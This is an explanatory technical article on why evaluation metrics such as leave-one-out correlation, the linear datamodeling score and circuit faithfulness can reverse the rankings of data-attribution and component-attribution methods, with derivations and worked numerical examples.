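# When evaluation metrics reverse the rankings of data-attribution and component-attribution methods

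## What do attribution scores claim, and what counts as a reversal?

Attribution methods divide credit for what a machine-learning model does. Data attribution scores each training example by its effect on a trained model's output for a particular input, called the query. Component attribution scores each internal part of the model, such as a single neuron or a connection between two layers, by its effect on an output. Engineers use data attribution to find mislabelled examples and to choose training data. Component attribution is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the inner workings of neural networks.

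Researchers use evaluation metrics to choose among attribution methods. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that an attribution result can do well on one metric and poorly on another. Sometimes the ranking of two methods reverses, with each beating the other on one of the metrics. Anyone who chose a method by its benchmark score then has reason to ask what the benchmark measured.

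### Two examples and their common form

A well-trained language model prefers "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" to the same sentence with "herself". In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the training sentences behind such preferences. They trained five small models on about 2.4 million sentences of English Wikipedia and, for each of 15 grammatical phenomena, scored every training sentence by its estimated influence on the preference. They set aside the sentences that directly exhibit the phenomenon, deleted the 60,000 highest-scored of the rest, and trained again from scratch. For comparison, they instead deleted 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency. Deleting the high-scored sentences reduced accuracy more than deleting the random ones for every phenomenon and every model, by a median of about 12 percentage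 points.

Component attribution applies the same idea to parts of the network. A model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, used this task on GPT-2 Small, an old, well-studied language model. They ran the model on the plural sentence but replaced the signal along one connection with the signal from the singular sentence. If the preference for "are" shrinks, that connection carried some of the information about grammatical number, and its score is the size of the drop. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 of these connections, or edges. They link its attention heads, which move information between word positions, and its MLP layers, which process the information at each position.

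Data-attribution and component-attribution methods both give each unit, whether a training example or a model component, a score that amounts to a prediction of how much the output will change if that unit is removed or replaced. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, define a data-attribution method as a function that assigns a score to every training example for a given query. They observe that the great majority of these methods are additive, meaning that the predicted effect of a group is the sum of its members' scores. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, build additivity into their definition of component attribution. Adding up their scores should predict the model's output after any chosen set of components is ablated (overwritten).

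The parallel is limited because retraining without an example gives a model that never saw it, while ablating a component overwrites it without removing it. As Shah and colleagues point out, ablation shifts the network's internal signals away from their usual range, and a component score predicts the effect of that shift. The score therefore depends on what the researcher puts in the component's place, which may be zero, an average, or the signal from another input.

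### The methods

Leave-one-out retraining directly measures the effect of each training example by deleting it, retraining the model, and recording the difference. Doing this for every example in a large training set takes too much compute, so researchers estimate the effects instead.

An influence function makes the estimate from the finished model. It combines gradients, which describe how the model's error responds to small changes in its parameters, with the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the error. The theory assumes that training has reached a true minimum, which is usually not the case for neural networks. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, add that the target is also disputed, because leave-one-out effects vary with the randomness of retraining and can miss the effects that examples have as a group. Dai and colleagues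 therefore interpret their scores as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as direct forecasts of retraining without it.

Park and colleagues' TRAK replaces the network with a linear approximation. It randomly projects the gradients to a manageable number of dimensions and averages the results over several separately trained models.

For components, exact patching is the procedure in the "keys" example, carried out for one component or edge at a time, and each measurement requires another run of the model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together by multiplying the difference between the two signals by a gradient. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges as edge attribution patching (EAP), scoring the whole network with only two forward runs and one backward run. The estimate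 can be inaccurate because a gradient describes the slope at a single point. The slope may be flat at the original signal even though a full swap would change the output a good deal. EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over several points (five in their experiments) on the path between the two inputs. IG stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for scoring input features.

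Exact patching thus relates to attribution patching roughly as leave-one-out retraining relates to influence functions. In each pair, the first method runs an experiment on a single unit and the second makes a first-order estimate of its result. Cases where exact patching loses to attribution patching deserve attention because we would expect it to beat its own approximation on any sensible metric.

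### The interventions behind the metrics

Leave-one-out (LOO) correlation uses the smallest available intervention, removing a single training example. Researchers retrain the model without that example, repeat this for a sample of examples, and correlate the changes in output with the attribution scores. Removing one example seldom changes the output much, and two training runs on identical data already produce somewhat different models, so a reliable measurement needs many repetitions. *LoRIF* (2026), a study of large-scale data attribution, tested the removal of only 50 examples, one at a time. It repeated the full-data run and all 50 removals with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

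Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which uses far larger interventions. Researchers train models on many random subsets of the data, add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset, and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the trained models' measured outputs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) call LDS a standard metric in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, and trace its error to randomness in retraining, randomness in the attribution method, and the limited number of subsets. LDS and LOO correlation can agree, as in the *LoRIF* experiment, where they ranked the methods in the same order.

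A top-k removal test evaluates only the top of a ranking. Researchers delete the k training examples scored highest for a query, retrain the model, and record how much the output changes or whether the prediction flips. *Datamodels* (2022) estimates that for about half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, deleting 250 or fewer well-chosen training images is enough to cause a misclassification. The choice of how to summarize the effect also matters, because a tiny effect can still be very reliable. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which deletes the top 2% of an image generator's training samples for each query, reports both the size of the effect and how reliably it differs from the effect of random deletion. The two measures broadly agreed in that study.

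Task-based tests put the scores to practical use. In the most common one, researchers flip some training labels and check whether ranking the examples by score puts the flipped ones at the top of the list to inspect. Other tests use the scores to select training data or to trace a fact to the documents that support it. Sindlinger and colleagues devised a version with a known answer. They trained one model with the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact and one without, to confirm that the model's ability to handle it came from those sentences. Then they tested whether influence scores could be used to identify them. On average the top-scored examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or fact. Park and colleagues consider task-based tests useful proxies but caution that the results may depend too much on the particular task.

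For component attribution, researchers mostly evaluate circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of a model's components and connections, proposed as the part that carries out a task. Keeping only the highest-scored edges turns a list of scores into a circuit. Circuit recovery measures how well a method's ranking of edges agrees with a reference circuit. It is usually summarized by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the reference circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.5. Syed and colleagues used reference circuits from earlier studies and acknowledged that circuits found by humans are imperfect. For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a model to implement a circuit they already knew.

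Faithfulness requires no reference circuit. Researchers ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and measure how much of the model's behaviour on the task remains. Mueller and colleagues express it as a ratio:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of task behaviour, such as the model's raw score (logit) for "are" minus its logit for "is". N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. Suppose m is 3 for the full network and −2 for the fully ablated network, in which every component carries the singular sentence's signal. If m is 2 for the circuit, then f = (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the difference in m between the fully ablated network and the full network.

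The ratio can exceed 1. For example, a circuit that leaves out the components that favor "is" might raise m to 4 and f to 1.2. This is an improvement if the goal is to find the components that help with the task, but an error if the goal is to copy the model accurately. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two summaries over a range of circuit sizes: CPR, the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better, and CMD, the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better.

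Circuit faithfulness also differs from exact patching in how many components are overwritten at once. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) states that, as a result, accurate scores for isolated components do not imply a faithful circuit.

### When a change of order is a reversal

A rank reversal occurs when method A beats method B on one metric and B beats A on another, with the same model, data and implementations, and both gaps are larger than the measurement error. The definition is strict because several other things look the same in a table of results.

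If two methods' confidence intervals overlap heavily on one metric, the methods are effectively tied, and an opposite order on another metric is no evidence of a reversal. In their paper on *Bergson*, a software library for data attribution, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) report a clear gap. On a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, they measured an LDS of 0.387 ± 0.039 for SOURCE, a method that approximates the course of training in segments, and 0.257 ± 0.015 for EK-FAC, a form of influence function. These 95% intervals, which are based on 400 retrained models, are well apart.

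Changing the model can also change the order of two methods, even when the task and metric stay the same. Mueller and colleagues used CMD to compare exact patching and EAP on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". On GPT-2 Small, the CMD was 0.02 for exact patching and 0.03 for EAP, close enough to call a tie without error bars. On Qwen-2.5 0.5B, another small language model, it was 0.49 for exact patching and 0.15 for EAP. Comparing CMD on one model with AUROC on another therefore cannot show that the metric caused a change of order. The mislabelled-data test raises a similar problem because flipping labels changes the training set. It is comparable with LDS in the strict sense only if researchers compute both on the altered data.

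Implementations need the same care, because "influence functions" refers to a family of methods. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) tested four ways of handling the inverse Hessian in *dattri*, a library with its own benchmark. Only two of the four did better than random scores under LDS on neural networks. Results reported for influence functions in two papers may therefore come from methods of quite different quality.

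Finally, a metric may fail to separate any of the methods. In the same benchmark, all nine algorithms did about as well as random on LOO correlation once the model was a neural network, although one of them, TRAK, did much better than random on LDS. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) introduces a method that matched or exceeded the strongest baselines on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with scores of 0.49 on LDS and 0.022 on LOO correlation. When the best score is 0.022, the order of the scores below it is probably noise, and a conflict between that order and the LDS order is very little evidence about the methods.

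### Kendall's tau on a small example

Kendall's tau measures how closely two metrics' rankings of methods agree. A pair of methods is concordant if both metrics put it in the same order and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of all pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite rankings give −1. If lower is better for a metric, as with CMD, its order has to be flipped before computing tau.

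The scores below are invented, and higher is better on both metrics.

| Method | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 ± 0.03 | 0.55 ± 0.05 |
| B | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 0.70 ± 0.05 |
| C | 0.10 ± 0.03 | 0.20 ± 0.05 |

Metric 1 gives the order A, B, C and metric 2 the order B, A, C. The pair A–B is discordant, while A–C and B–C are concordant, so τ = (2 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.33.

If the model, data and implementations are the same in both columns, A and B form a rank reversal. Their intervals are 0.37–0.43 against 0.27–0.33 on metric 1, and 0.50–0.60 against 0.65–0.75 on metric 2. Now widen the error on metric 2 to ± 0.10. A's interval then reaches up to 0.65 and B's begins at 0.60, so the data no longer establish a reversal. Tau is still 0.33, because it depends only on the order of the central estimates. (Overlap is a rough test. When researchers judge two methods on the same retrained models,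 part of the error cancels in the difference, and an interval for the difference itself is more informative.)

With three methods, tau can also take only four values (1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1), and two random rankings will be exact opposites one time in six. Suppose a third metric gave A, B and C scores of 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, each with an error of ± 0.03. Its tau with metric 1 would be −1, the strongest disagreement possible, yet none of the three pairs would count as a reversal because the differences between the scores are smaller than their errors.

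## Why do leave-one-out correlation and the linear datamodeling score judge influence functions and TRAK differently?

Influence functions and TRAK both start out as estimates of how a model's output changes after retraining without a single example. In the *dattri* benchmark by Deng and colleagues, neither predicted single removals from a neural network well, but TRAK had the highest LDS. The metrics could disagree because retraining is random or because the effects of removing examples do not simply add up. Randomness alone can account for the results in this benchmark, and it sharply lowers leave-one-out correlation without reversing the methods' ranking.

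### From an example's weight to an influence score

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, set out the standard derivation. Training looks for the parameters θ* that minimize J(θ), the average loss over N training examples. Now give one example, z, an adjustable extra weight ε, so that training minimizes

J(θ) + (ε/N) L(z, θ)

where L is the loss on that example. Ordinary training corresponds to ε = 0, and ε = −1 removes the example. At a minimum the gradient is zero, whatever the value of ε. Differentiating this condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

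H · dθ/dε + (1/N) ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

where H is the Hessian of J. Solving for dθ/dε and moving from ε = 0 to ε = −1 along that slope gives the estimated shift in the parameters:

θ(without z) − θ* ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The output f for the query then changes by approximately

(1/N) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The example's gradient ∇L gives the direction in which removing it pushes the parameters. H⁻¹ enlarges the movement in flat directions, where moving the parameters raises the loss on the other examples only slightly, and ∇f picks out the part of the movement that affects the query. The factor 1/N is the same for every example, so researchers usually drop it.

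A one-parameter model illustrates the error in the influence function's estimate. Suppose the training data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the loss is half the squared error, and the model's output is its single parameter. Training gives the mean, 4. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the last number is 4 − 10 = −6, so the influence function predicts that removing 10 will change the output by −6/5 = −1.2. The mean of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the true change is −1.5. The estimate falls short because it uses the curvature of the full dataset, including the removed number's contribution.

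With thousands of examples, this error is usually small. However, the derivation requires both a finished training run and a unique minimum, which regularized logistic regression has but neural networks generally lack. In practice, researchers plug the final parameters of a single training run into the formula and add a small constant, called damping, to the diagonal of H to make it invertible.

### How TRAK gets its scores

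Park and colleagues avoid the network's complicated loss surface by replacing the network with a model for which the effect of removing one training example can be approximated well. For a binary classifier, that model is logistic regression. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) writes out the steps in a form that also covers other losses.

1. **Linearize.** Near the trained parameters, the network's output for training input i is roughly gᵢᵀθ + bᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters and bᵢ is a constant. This is a linear model with gradients as its input features.
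2. **Project.** A gradient has one entry for every parameter in the network. Multiplying it by a random matrix compresses it to a vector φᵢ with only k entries, while roughly preserving the inner products between gradients.
3. **Approximate leave-one-out.** In the compressed linear model, a standard formula estimates the effect of removing example i on the query q:

ℓ′ᵢ φ_qᵀ A⁻¹ φᵢ / (1 − ℓ″ᵢ φᵢᵀ A⁻¹ φᵢ), with A = Σⱼ ℓ″ⱼ φⱼ φⱼᵀ

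4. **Average.** The whole calculation is repeated for several separately trained models, and TRAK combines the results. A final thresholding step shrinks weak scores, on the assumption that only a few training examples matter for any one query.

Here ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the first and second derivatives of an example's loss with respect to the model's output. The numerator is an influence function for the linear model, and the denominator corrects for the curvature lost when the example is removed. In the five-number case, every φ is 1 and A is 5. The numerator is −1.2 and the denominator is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, so the result is −1.5, which is exactly right.

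Park and colleagues found that leaving out the denominator and the ℓ″ weights made little practical difference, so the usual implementation computes only ℓ′ᵢ φ_qᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ, where Φ stacks the compressed gradients of all the training examples. This expression closely resembles the influence-function formula. TRAK differs mainly in that it uses several models and a compressed approximation of the curvature that takes little compute.

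### Where TRAK loses accuracy

Tong and colleagues analyzed the error from each of the first three steps, measuring it against the exact effect of removing a single training example. They considered two extreme cases, a query identical to one of the training examples and a query statistically independent of all of them. With n training examples and a true parameter vector of length B, removing the identical example has an effect of order B²/n on the first query. Removing any example has an effect of at most order B/n on the independent query, up to small factors. Since B is large in the models they study, the two cases should be easy to tell apart.

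In both cases, linearization introduces an error of the same order of magnitude as the effect itself. TRAK's scores can therefore be badly wrong as estimates of the effect's size, and the exact order of the examples can also change. The approximate leave-one-out formula adds an error about √n times smaller than the effect, which is negligible in a large dataset.

Projection does the most damage to the separation between strong and weak examples. If the network has d parameters, projecting to k dimensions multiplies the large effects by about k/d and the small ones by about √(k/d). Keeping a quarter of the dimensions therefore leaves about a quarter of the large effect and half of the small one. The gap remains only if k is much larger than d/B².

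In a simulation with three classes and 200 parameters, Tong and colleagues divided the 5th percentile of the large effects by the 95th percentile of the small effects. A ratio below 1 means the two groups overlap. The ratio was 1.66 for the exact effects, 1.49 after linearization and still 1.49 after the leave-one-out step. Projection lowered it to 1.42 with 150 dimensions, 1.11 with 100, 0.89 with 50 and 0.42 with 20.

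TRAK can thus find the strongly influential examples but rank the rest incorrectly. The proofs apply only to models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most modern networks, although experiments on CIFAR-10 gave qualitatively similar results. The proofs also don't cover averaging over models, which is discussed separately and affects TRAK's benchmark scores a good deal.

### Two formulas for the same effects

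Let τᵢ be a method's score for training example i, with the sign chosen so that a positive score means that the example raises the query's output. (This reverses the sign of the removal effects derived above.) Write f(S) for the output of a model trained on dataset S, and D for the full training set. The two metrics are

LOO correlation = corr over i of ( τᵢ , f(D) − f(D without i) )

LDS = rank corr over j of ( Σ τᵢ for i in Sⱼ , f(Sⱼ) )

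where S₁, S₂ and so on are random subsets of equal size. Deng and colleagues use the Pearson correlation for LOO and the Spearman rank correlation for LDS. Researchers compute both for each query and average over queries.

The two formulas would usually rank methods in the same order if retraining had no randomness and the effects of examples simply added up. In that case, f(Sⱼ) is a constant plus the sum of the true effects of the examples in Sⱼ. For random subsets of a fixed size, the Pearson correlation between the summed scores and the summed effects equals the Pearson correlation between the individual scores and the individual effects. Using ranks changes the value slightly, but it would seldom change the order of the methods when the sums are over many examples.

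In that idealized case, LDS and LOO correlation would rank all methods alike. If they disagree in practice, either retraining noise has distorted one of them or the examples' effects depend on which other examples are present. For an additive method, LDS tests the same scores as LOO correlation with a much stronger signal, rather than a separate ability to predict the effects of groups.

### What the *dattri* benchmark found

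Deng and colleagues ran both metrics on two models trained on the same 5,000 images of handwritten digits, with 500 test images as queries. One model was a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, and the other was a small neural network, a three-layer perceptron with about 110,000 parameters. For LOO correlation, they retrained each model 5,000 times, leaving out a different image each time. For LDS, they trained 100 models on random halves of the data. They reserved 50 for methods that average over models and used the other 50 to measure the outputs.

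The two metrics largely agreed on logistic regression. Every method did better than random on both. Influence functions did best, except for a version that approximates the Hessian by Arnoldi iteration. TRAK did about as well when it averaged over 10 or 50 models and worse when it used only one.

On the neural network, no method scored well on LOO correlation. LDS also fell for most methods, but it still distinguished between them, and TRAK with 50 models scored highest. Deng and colleagues concluded that LOO is not a good evaluation metric for non-linear models.

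LOO correlation collapses here, but the rankings do not reverse. Deng and colleagues report no method that clearly beat TRAK on LOO and lost to it on LDS, and any changes in order among the neural network's LOO scores are between methods that all did badly. Influence functions lead on logistic regression and TRAK leads on the neural network, but that is a change of model. The benchmark also covers larger networks, including an image classifier, a music generator and a small language model, where only TRAK with averaging achieved useful LDS values. Influence functions required too much computation to run on these networks. Deng and colleagues did not measure LOO correlation on them, so those experiments cannot show a reversal between the two metrics.

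A low LOO correlation could mean that the scores are bad or that the measured effects are unreliable. For TRAK, the LDS result supports the second explanation, because scores that predict the effects of random halves of the training set should also contain information about single examples, provided that the effects are roughly additive. For the influence functions that failed on both metrics, the results are consistent with either explanation.

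Part of TRAK's advantage in *dattri* may come from averaging over models rather than from the way TRAK scores examples. Deng and colleagues tested TRAK with 1, 10 and 50 models but did not do the same for influence functions. When Bae and colleagues averaged several methods over 10 training runs, influence functions also improved greatly.

### How randomness hides a single example

Retraining noise comes from the random starting parameters and the random order of the data. Bae and colleagues cite earlier work finding that this noise often exceeds the effect of removing one example. They describe a less noisy version of the leave-one-out effect, expected leave-one-out, which is the average output over many runs with the example minus the average over many runs without it.

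A calculation with invented numbers shows how badly this can affect a correlation. Suppose that the true effects of single examples on a query have a standard deviation of 0.01 and that the output varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. Even perfect scores cannot predict the seed noise. Their highest expected correlation with the measurements is

√( effect variance / (effect variance + noise variance / R) )

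where R is the number of retrainings averaged for each removal. With one retraining this is √(0.0001 / 0.0101), or about 0.10. Averaging 100 retrainings reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01, equal to that of the effects, and raises the ceiling to about 0.71. (Noise in the output of the full-data model does not matter here, because it shifts every measured difference for the query by the same amount.)

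Now suppose there are 10,000 training examples, with independent, additive effects averaging zero. The total effect of a random half of the data then has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × ¼) × 0.01 = 0.5. This is five times the seed noise, so a perfect method can reach a correlation of about 0.98 with a single retraining per subset.

| Examples removed | Retrainings averaged | SD of effect | SD of remaining noise | Highest expected correlation |
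|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Random 100 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Random 5,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

By this measure, removing 100 random examples and retraining once is as informative as removing a single example and retraining 100 times. The table assumes that noise is the same at every subset size. Models trained on half the data may well vary more between seeds, but the noise would have to be several times larger before LDS lost its advantage.

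If two methods' scores correlate at 0.6 and 0.4 with the true effects, their expected LOO correlations are 0.06 and 0.04 with one retraining per single removal. With random halves, they are about 0.59 and 0.39. *Dattri* measured its LOO effects with one retraining per image, so a similar loss of signal is plausible there, though the noise in its network may be larger or smaller than in this example.

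The same calculation explains why noise alone produces ties rather than reversals. Noise unrelated to the scores multiplies every method's expected correlation by the same factor. The better method stays ahead on average, but the gap becomes so small that chance can decide the order in any one experiment. When the *LoRIF* study averaged 50 seeds for each removal, LOO correlation and LDS agreed on the order.

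### SOURCE and the size of the removed subset

If noise is the problem, correlations should fall sharply when researchers remove one example instead of a larger group. Bae and colleagues tested this while evaluating SOURCE, their own attribution method.

SOURCE follows the effect of an example through training. Each time the example appears in a batch, it changes the parameters slightly, and later training steps amplify or dampen that change. Unrolling, which differentiates through every step, would track this exactly but requires a record of the whole training run. SOURCE instead divides the run into a few segments, three in most of the experiments, and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each, so it needs only six saved versions of the model.

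The difference from an ordinary influence function is clearest in a flat direction of the loss. For a direction with curvature σ, the influence function multiplies the gradient by 1/σ. A segment of K steps with learning rate η instead gives the factor

(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

With η = 0.1, K = 100 and σ = 0.001, the influence function's factor is 1,000 and SOURCE's is about 10. The smaller factor reflects how far 100 steps of training could move the parameters. In steep directions, where training has time to converge, the two factors are nearly equal. Damping has a similar effect to limiting training time, so a damped influence function can work reasonably well even though its theory assumes that training has finished.

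Bae and colleagues computed LDS for subsets ranging from small fractions of the data to all but one example. They used 100 random subsets at each size and retrained on each between 5 and 100 times, depending on the task. SOURCE scored above the other methods at nearly all sizes, and the methods usually ranked in the same order. When the subsets left out only one example, the correlations of all methods dropped substantially.

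Worse approximations probably did not cause that drop. A first-order estimate starts from the model trained on all the data, so its error should be smallest when the dataset hardly changes, yet the correlations fell there. The signal is weakest there, which fits the noise explanation. Bae and colleagues also report that averaging more retrainings per subset improved the LDS of several methods, so noise evidently lowers the scores even with larger removals.

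The rankings were stable with respect to subset size, but not with respect to training. On two tasks with corrupted data, where Bae and colleagues stopped training after three passes, influence functions did worse than TracIn, although they had done better in the earlier experiments. TracIn adds up the agreement between the gradients of the training example and the query at several points during training, and it does not assume that training has reached a minimum. SOURCE, which allows for unfinished training, remained ahead of both. Here the models and data changed while the metric stayed the same. (SOURCE's one exception to the top LDS was on CIFAR-10 with averaging over 10 models.)

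### What do influence functions estimate?

The argument for keeping LOO correlation is that researchers derived influence functions to estimate the effect of leaving out an example. If the estimates fail that test, switching to one that gives higher scores does not improve the estimates. Averaging over more retrainings can also reduce the noise, so the large amount of compute required is not evidence that the target is wrong.

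Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why the estimates disagree with leave-one-out retraining in neural networks. They broke the disagreement into five parts:

- **Warm start.** An influence function describes a change near the trained model, while retraining usually starts from fresh random parameters and may end at a different solution.
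- **Proximity.** Damping has the effect of penalizing movement away from the trained parameters. Retraining has no such penalty.
- **Non-convergence.** If the original training stopped early, continuing it without an example changes the model partly because it trains for longer.
- **Linearization.** The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- **Solver error.** Large models require an approximate calculation of the inverse Hessian's effect.

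Across classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modeling, the first three parts caused most of the disagreement. For most of the networks, the linearization and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. The influence function formula was therefore a fairly accurate estimate of a quantity other than the effect of leave-one-out retraining.

Bae and colleagues call the quantity it approximates the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). In the notation used above, with θ₀ for the trained parameters, the PBRF for removing example z gives the parameters that minimize

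(1/N) Σᵢ D(hᵢ(θ), hᵢ(θ₀)) − (1/N) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here hᵢ(θ) is the model's prediction for example i. The first term penalizes changes in the predictions. If the loss is half the squared error, D is half the squared difference between the new and old predictions. The second term rewards a higher loss on z, which undoes some of what the model learned from it, and the third keeps the parameters close to their original values. The PBRF is thus a local edit of an existing model, and the damping λ partly determines how strong the edit is.

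Later work has adopted this interpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies it to networks that are non-convex or have not finished training. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies influence on groups of examples, evaluates against the PBRF instead of the response to the ordinary training objective.

How well this defends influence functions depends on what the user wants to know. Bae and colleagues' argument is good for non-convergence, because a user asking about one example doesn't care about the effects of extra training. The PBRF may therefore be a better target than continued training without that example. The argument is weaker for the warm-start gap. Someone who plans to delete data and retrain from scratch needs a prediction about the new model, and a correct description of a local edit may not provide one.

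The PBRF also cannot explain why LOO correlation and LDS disagree. Both metrics retrain the model, usually from scratch, so the mismatch between the PBRF and retraining should lower an influence function's score on both. This mismatch helps explain the poor results of influence functions on neural networks in *dattri*, while noise explains why TRAK also scored poorly on LOO correlation.

### Removing the randomness

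*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead holds the noise fixed by using the same starting parameters and data order in every retraining, so the output changes only when the training data change. The question is then how one particular model would have turned out with different data and everything else the same.

For ordinary retraining, Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts. One is the squared distance between the prediction and the average output over seeds, which a better method can reduce. The other is the variance of the output around that average, which no method can reduce. Fixing the randomness makes the variance zero, so a perfect method could predict each output exactly.

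Their method, MAGIC, computes the exact derivative of the final output with respect to every example's weight. It works backwards from the trained model through each training step, adding up the effects of the example weights at that step. It neither assumes that training has reached a minimum nor approximates the Hessian. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), a follow-up, calls this derivative the metagradient and notes that one metagradient per query yields predictions for every subset of the data. MAGIC is still an influence function in the original sense, a first-order estimate of the response to a change in example weights.

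Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the training data and computing LDS. They compared it with TRAK and EK-FAC, the influence-function approximation that appeared in the *Bergson* comparison. With 1% of the training data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and the baselines scored about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the baselines did no better than random.

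These results show that a first-order estimate can predict the effect of removing many training examples from a neural network almost perfectly, so the low scores of ordinary influence functions do not mean that the basic idea fails for non-convex models. Some of the gap between them and MAGIC comes from their approximations of the derivative, and some comes from a different target, because TRAK and EK-FAC are designed to predict average behaviour over training runs while MAGIC predicts the particular run being tested. TRAK's and EK-FAC's predictions also had the wrong order of magnitude, which does not affect LDS or LOO correlation because correlations do not depend on scale.

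MAGIC's LDS fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, whereas correlations in the SOURCE experiments were lowest when only one example was removed. Two sources of error could explain the difference. The straight-line approximation is most accurate for small removals, and it is the main source of error when there is no seed noise. When there is seed noise, the effect of a small removal is too small to measure. However, the smallest removal in the MAGIC experiments was 1% of the data, so they do not show how well its scores predict single removals. Measuring LOO correlation with fixed randomness would directly test the noise explanation, because the scores should do well there if noise is what ruins the usual LOO test.

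Fixing the seed does not always make the response predictable. Ilyas and Engstrom require training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight causes only a small change in the derivative. If training is not smooth, removing one example can produce a very different model, even if the run is otherwise identical, and no simple sum of scores will predict the result. They found that a few hundred steps of preliminary training can make the rest of the run smooth enough, but the scores then omit the influence of the data from those steps. The method is also computationally demanding for many queries, since each one takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model.

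MAGIC can fail on longer runs. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), the calculation overflowed on the full training run of an 86-million-parameter language model. Limiting the size of the gradients during the backward pass prevented the overflow, but LDS reached only 0.17–0.22. For a 152-million-parameter model, the same study restricted attribution to four windows of 100 training steps, each starting from a partly trained model, and obtained an LDS of 0.86–0.99. Attribution can therefore be nearly exact over short stretches of training, but data's influence over a full run can still be hard to predict, even with the seed fixed.

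## Do scores for single removals predict what happens when many things are removed?

MAGIC, like most attribution methods, predicts the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up their individual scores. Its predictions became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom deleted more of the training data. If training examples can substitute for one another, the sum can be badly wrong even when every individual score is perfect. LOO correlation and LDS may then rank different methods highest, even without retraining noise.

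### Two duplicates

Suppose a model answers a query correctly only when its training set contains at least one of two identical examples. Its output is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Deleting either duplicate leaves the output at 1 because the other remains, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 0. Deleting both lowers the output by 1, but the sum of the two effects predicts no change.

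A coin toss now decides whether each duplicate goes into the training set, which is close to how researchers draw random halves of a large dataset. With the first duplicate present, the output is always 1. Without it, the output is 1 only if the second duplicate is present, so it averages 0.5. The best linear predictor gives the first duplicate a weight equal to the difference, 0.5, and by symmetry gives the second the same weight. Adding a constant of 0.25 makes the average prediction match the average output.

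| Duplicates in the training set | Probability | Output | Best additive prediction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One | 1/2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1/4 | 1 | 1.25 |

The predictions are off by 0.25 in every row, and their Pearson correlation with the output is 0.82. No additive scores do better. The exact leave-one-out effects, which are both 0, predict the same output for every subset, so their predictions have no correlation with the actual output.

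Adding a few more examples produces a full rank reversal. A third example raises the output by 0.2 regardless of the others, and seven more have no effect. Method A reports the exact leave-one-out effects, which are 0.2 for the third example and 0 for the rest. Method B reports the half-subset weights, which are 0.5 for each duplicate, 0.2 for the third example and 0 for the rest.

| Test | Method A | Method B |
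|---|---:|---:|
| LOO correlation | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Correlation over random subsets | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Drop in output after deleting the two top-scored examples | 0.2 | 1.0 |

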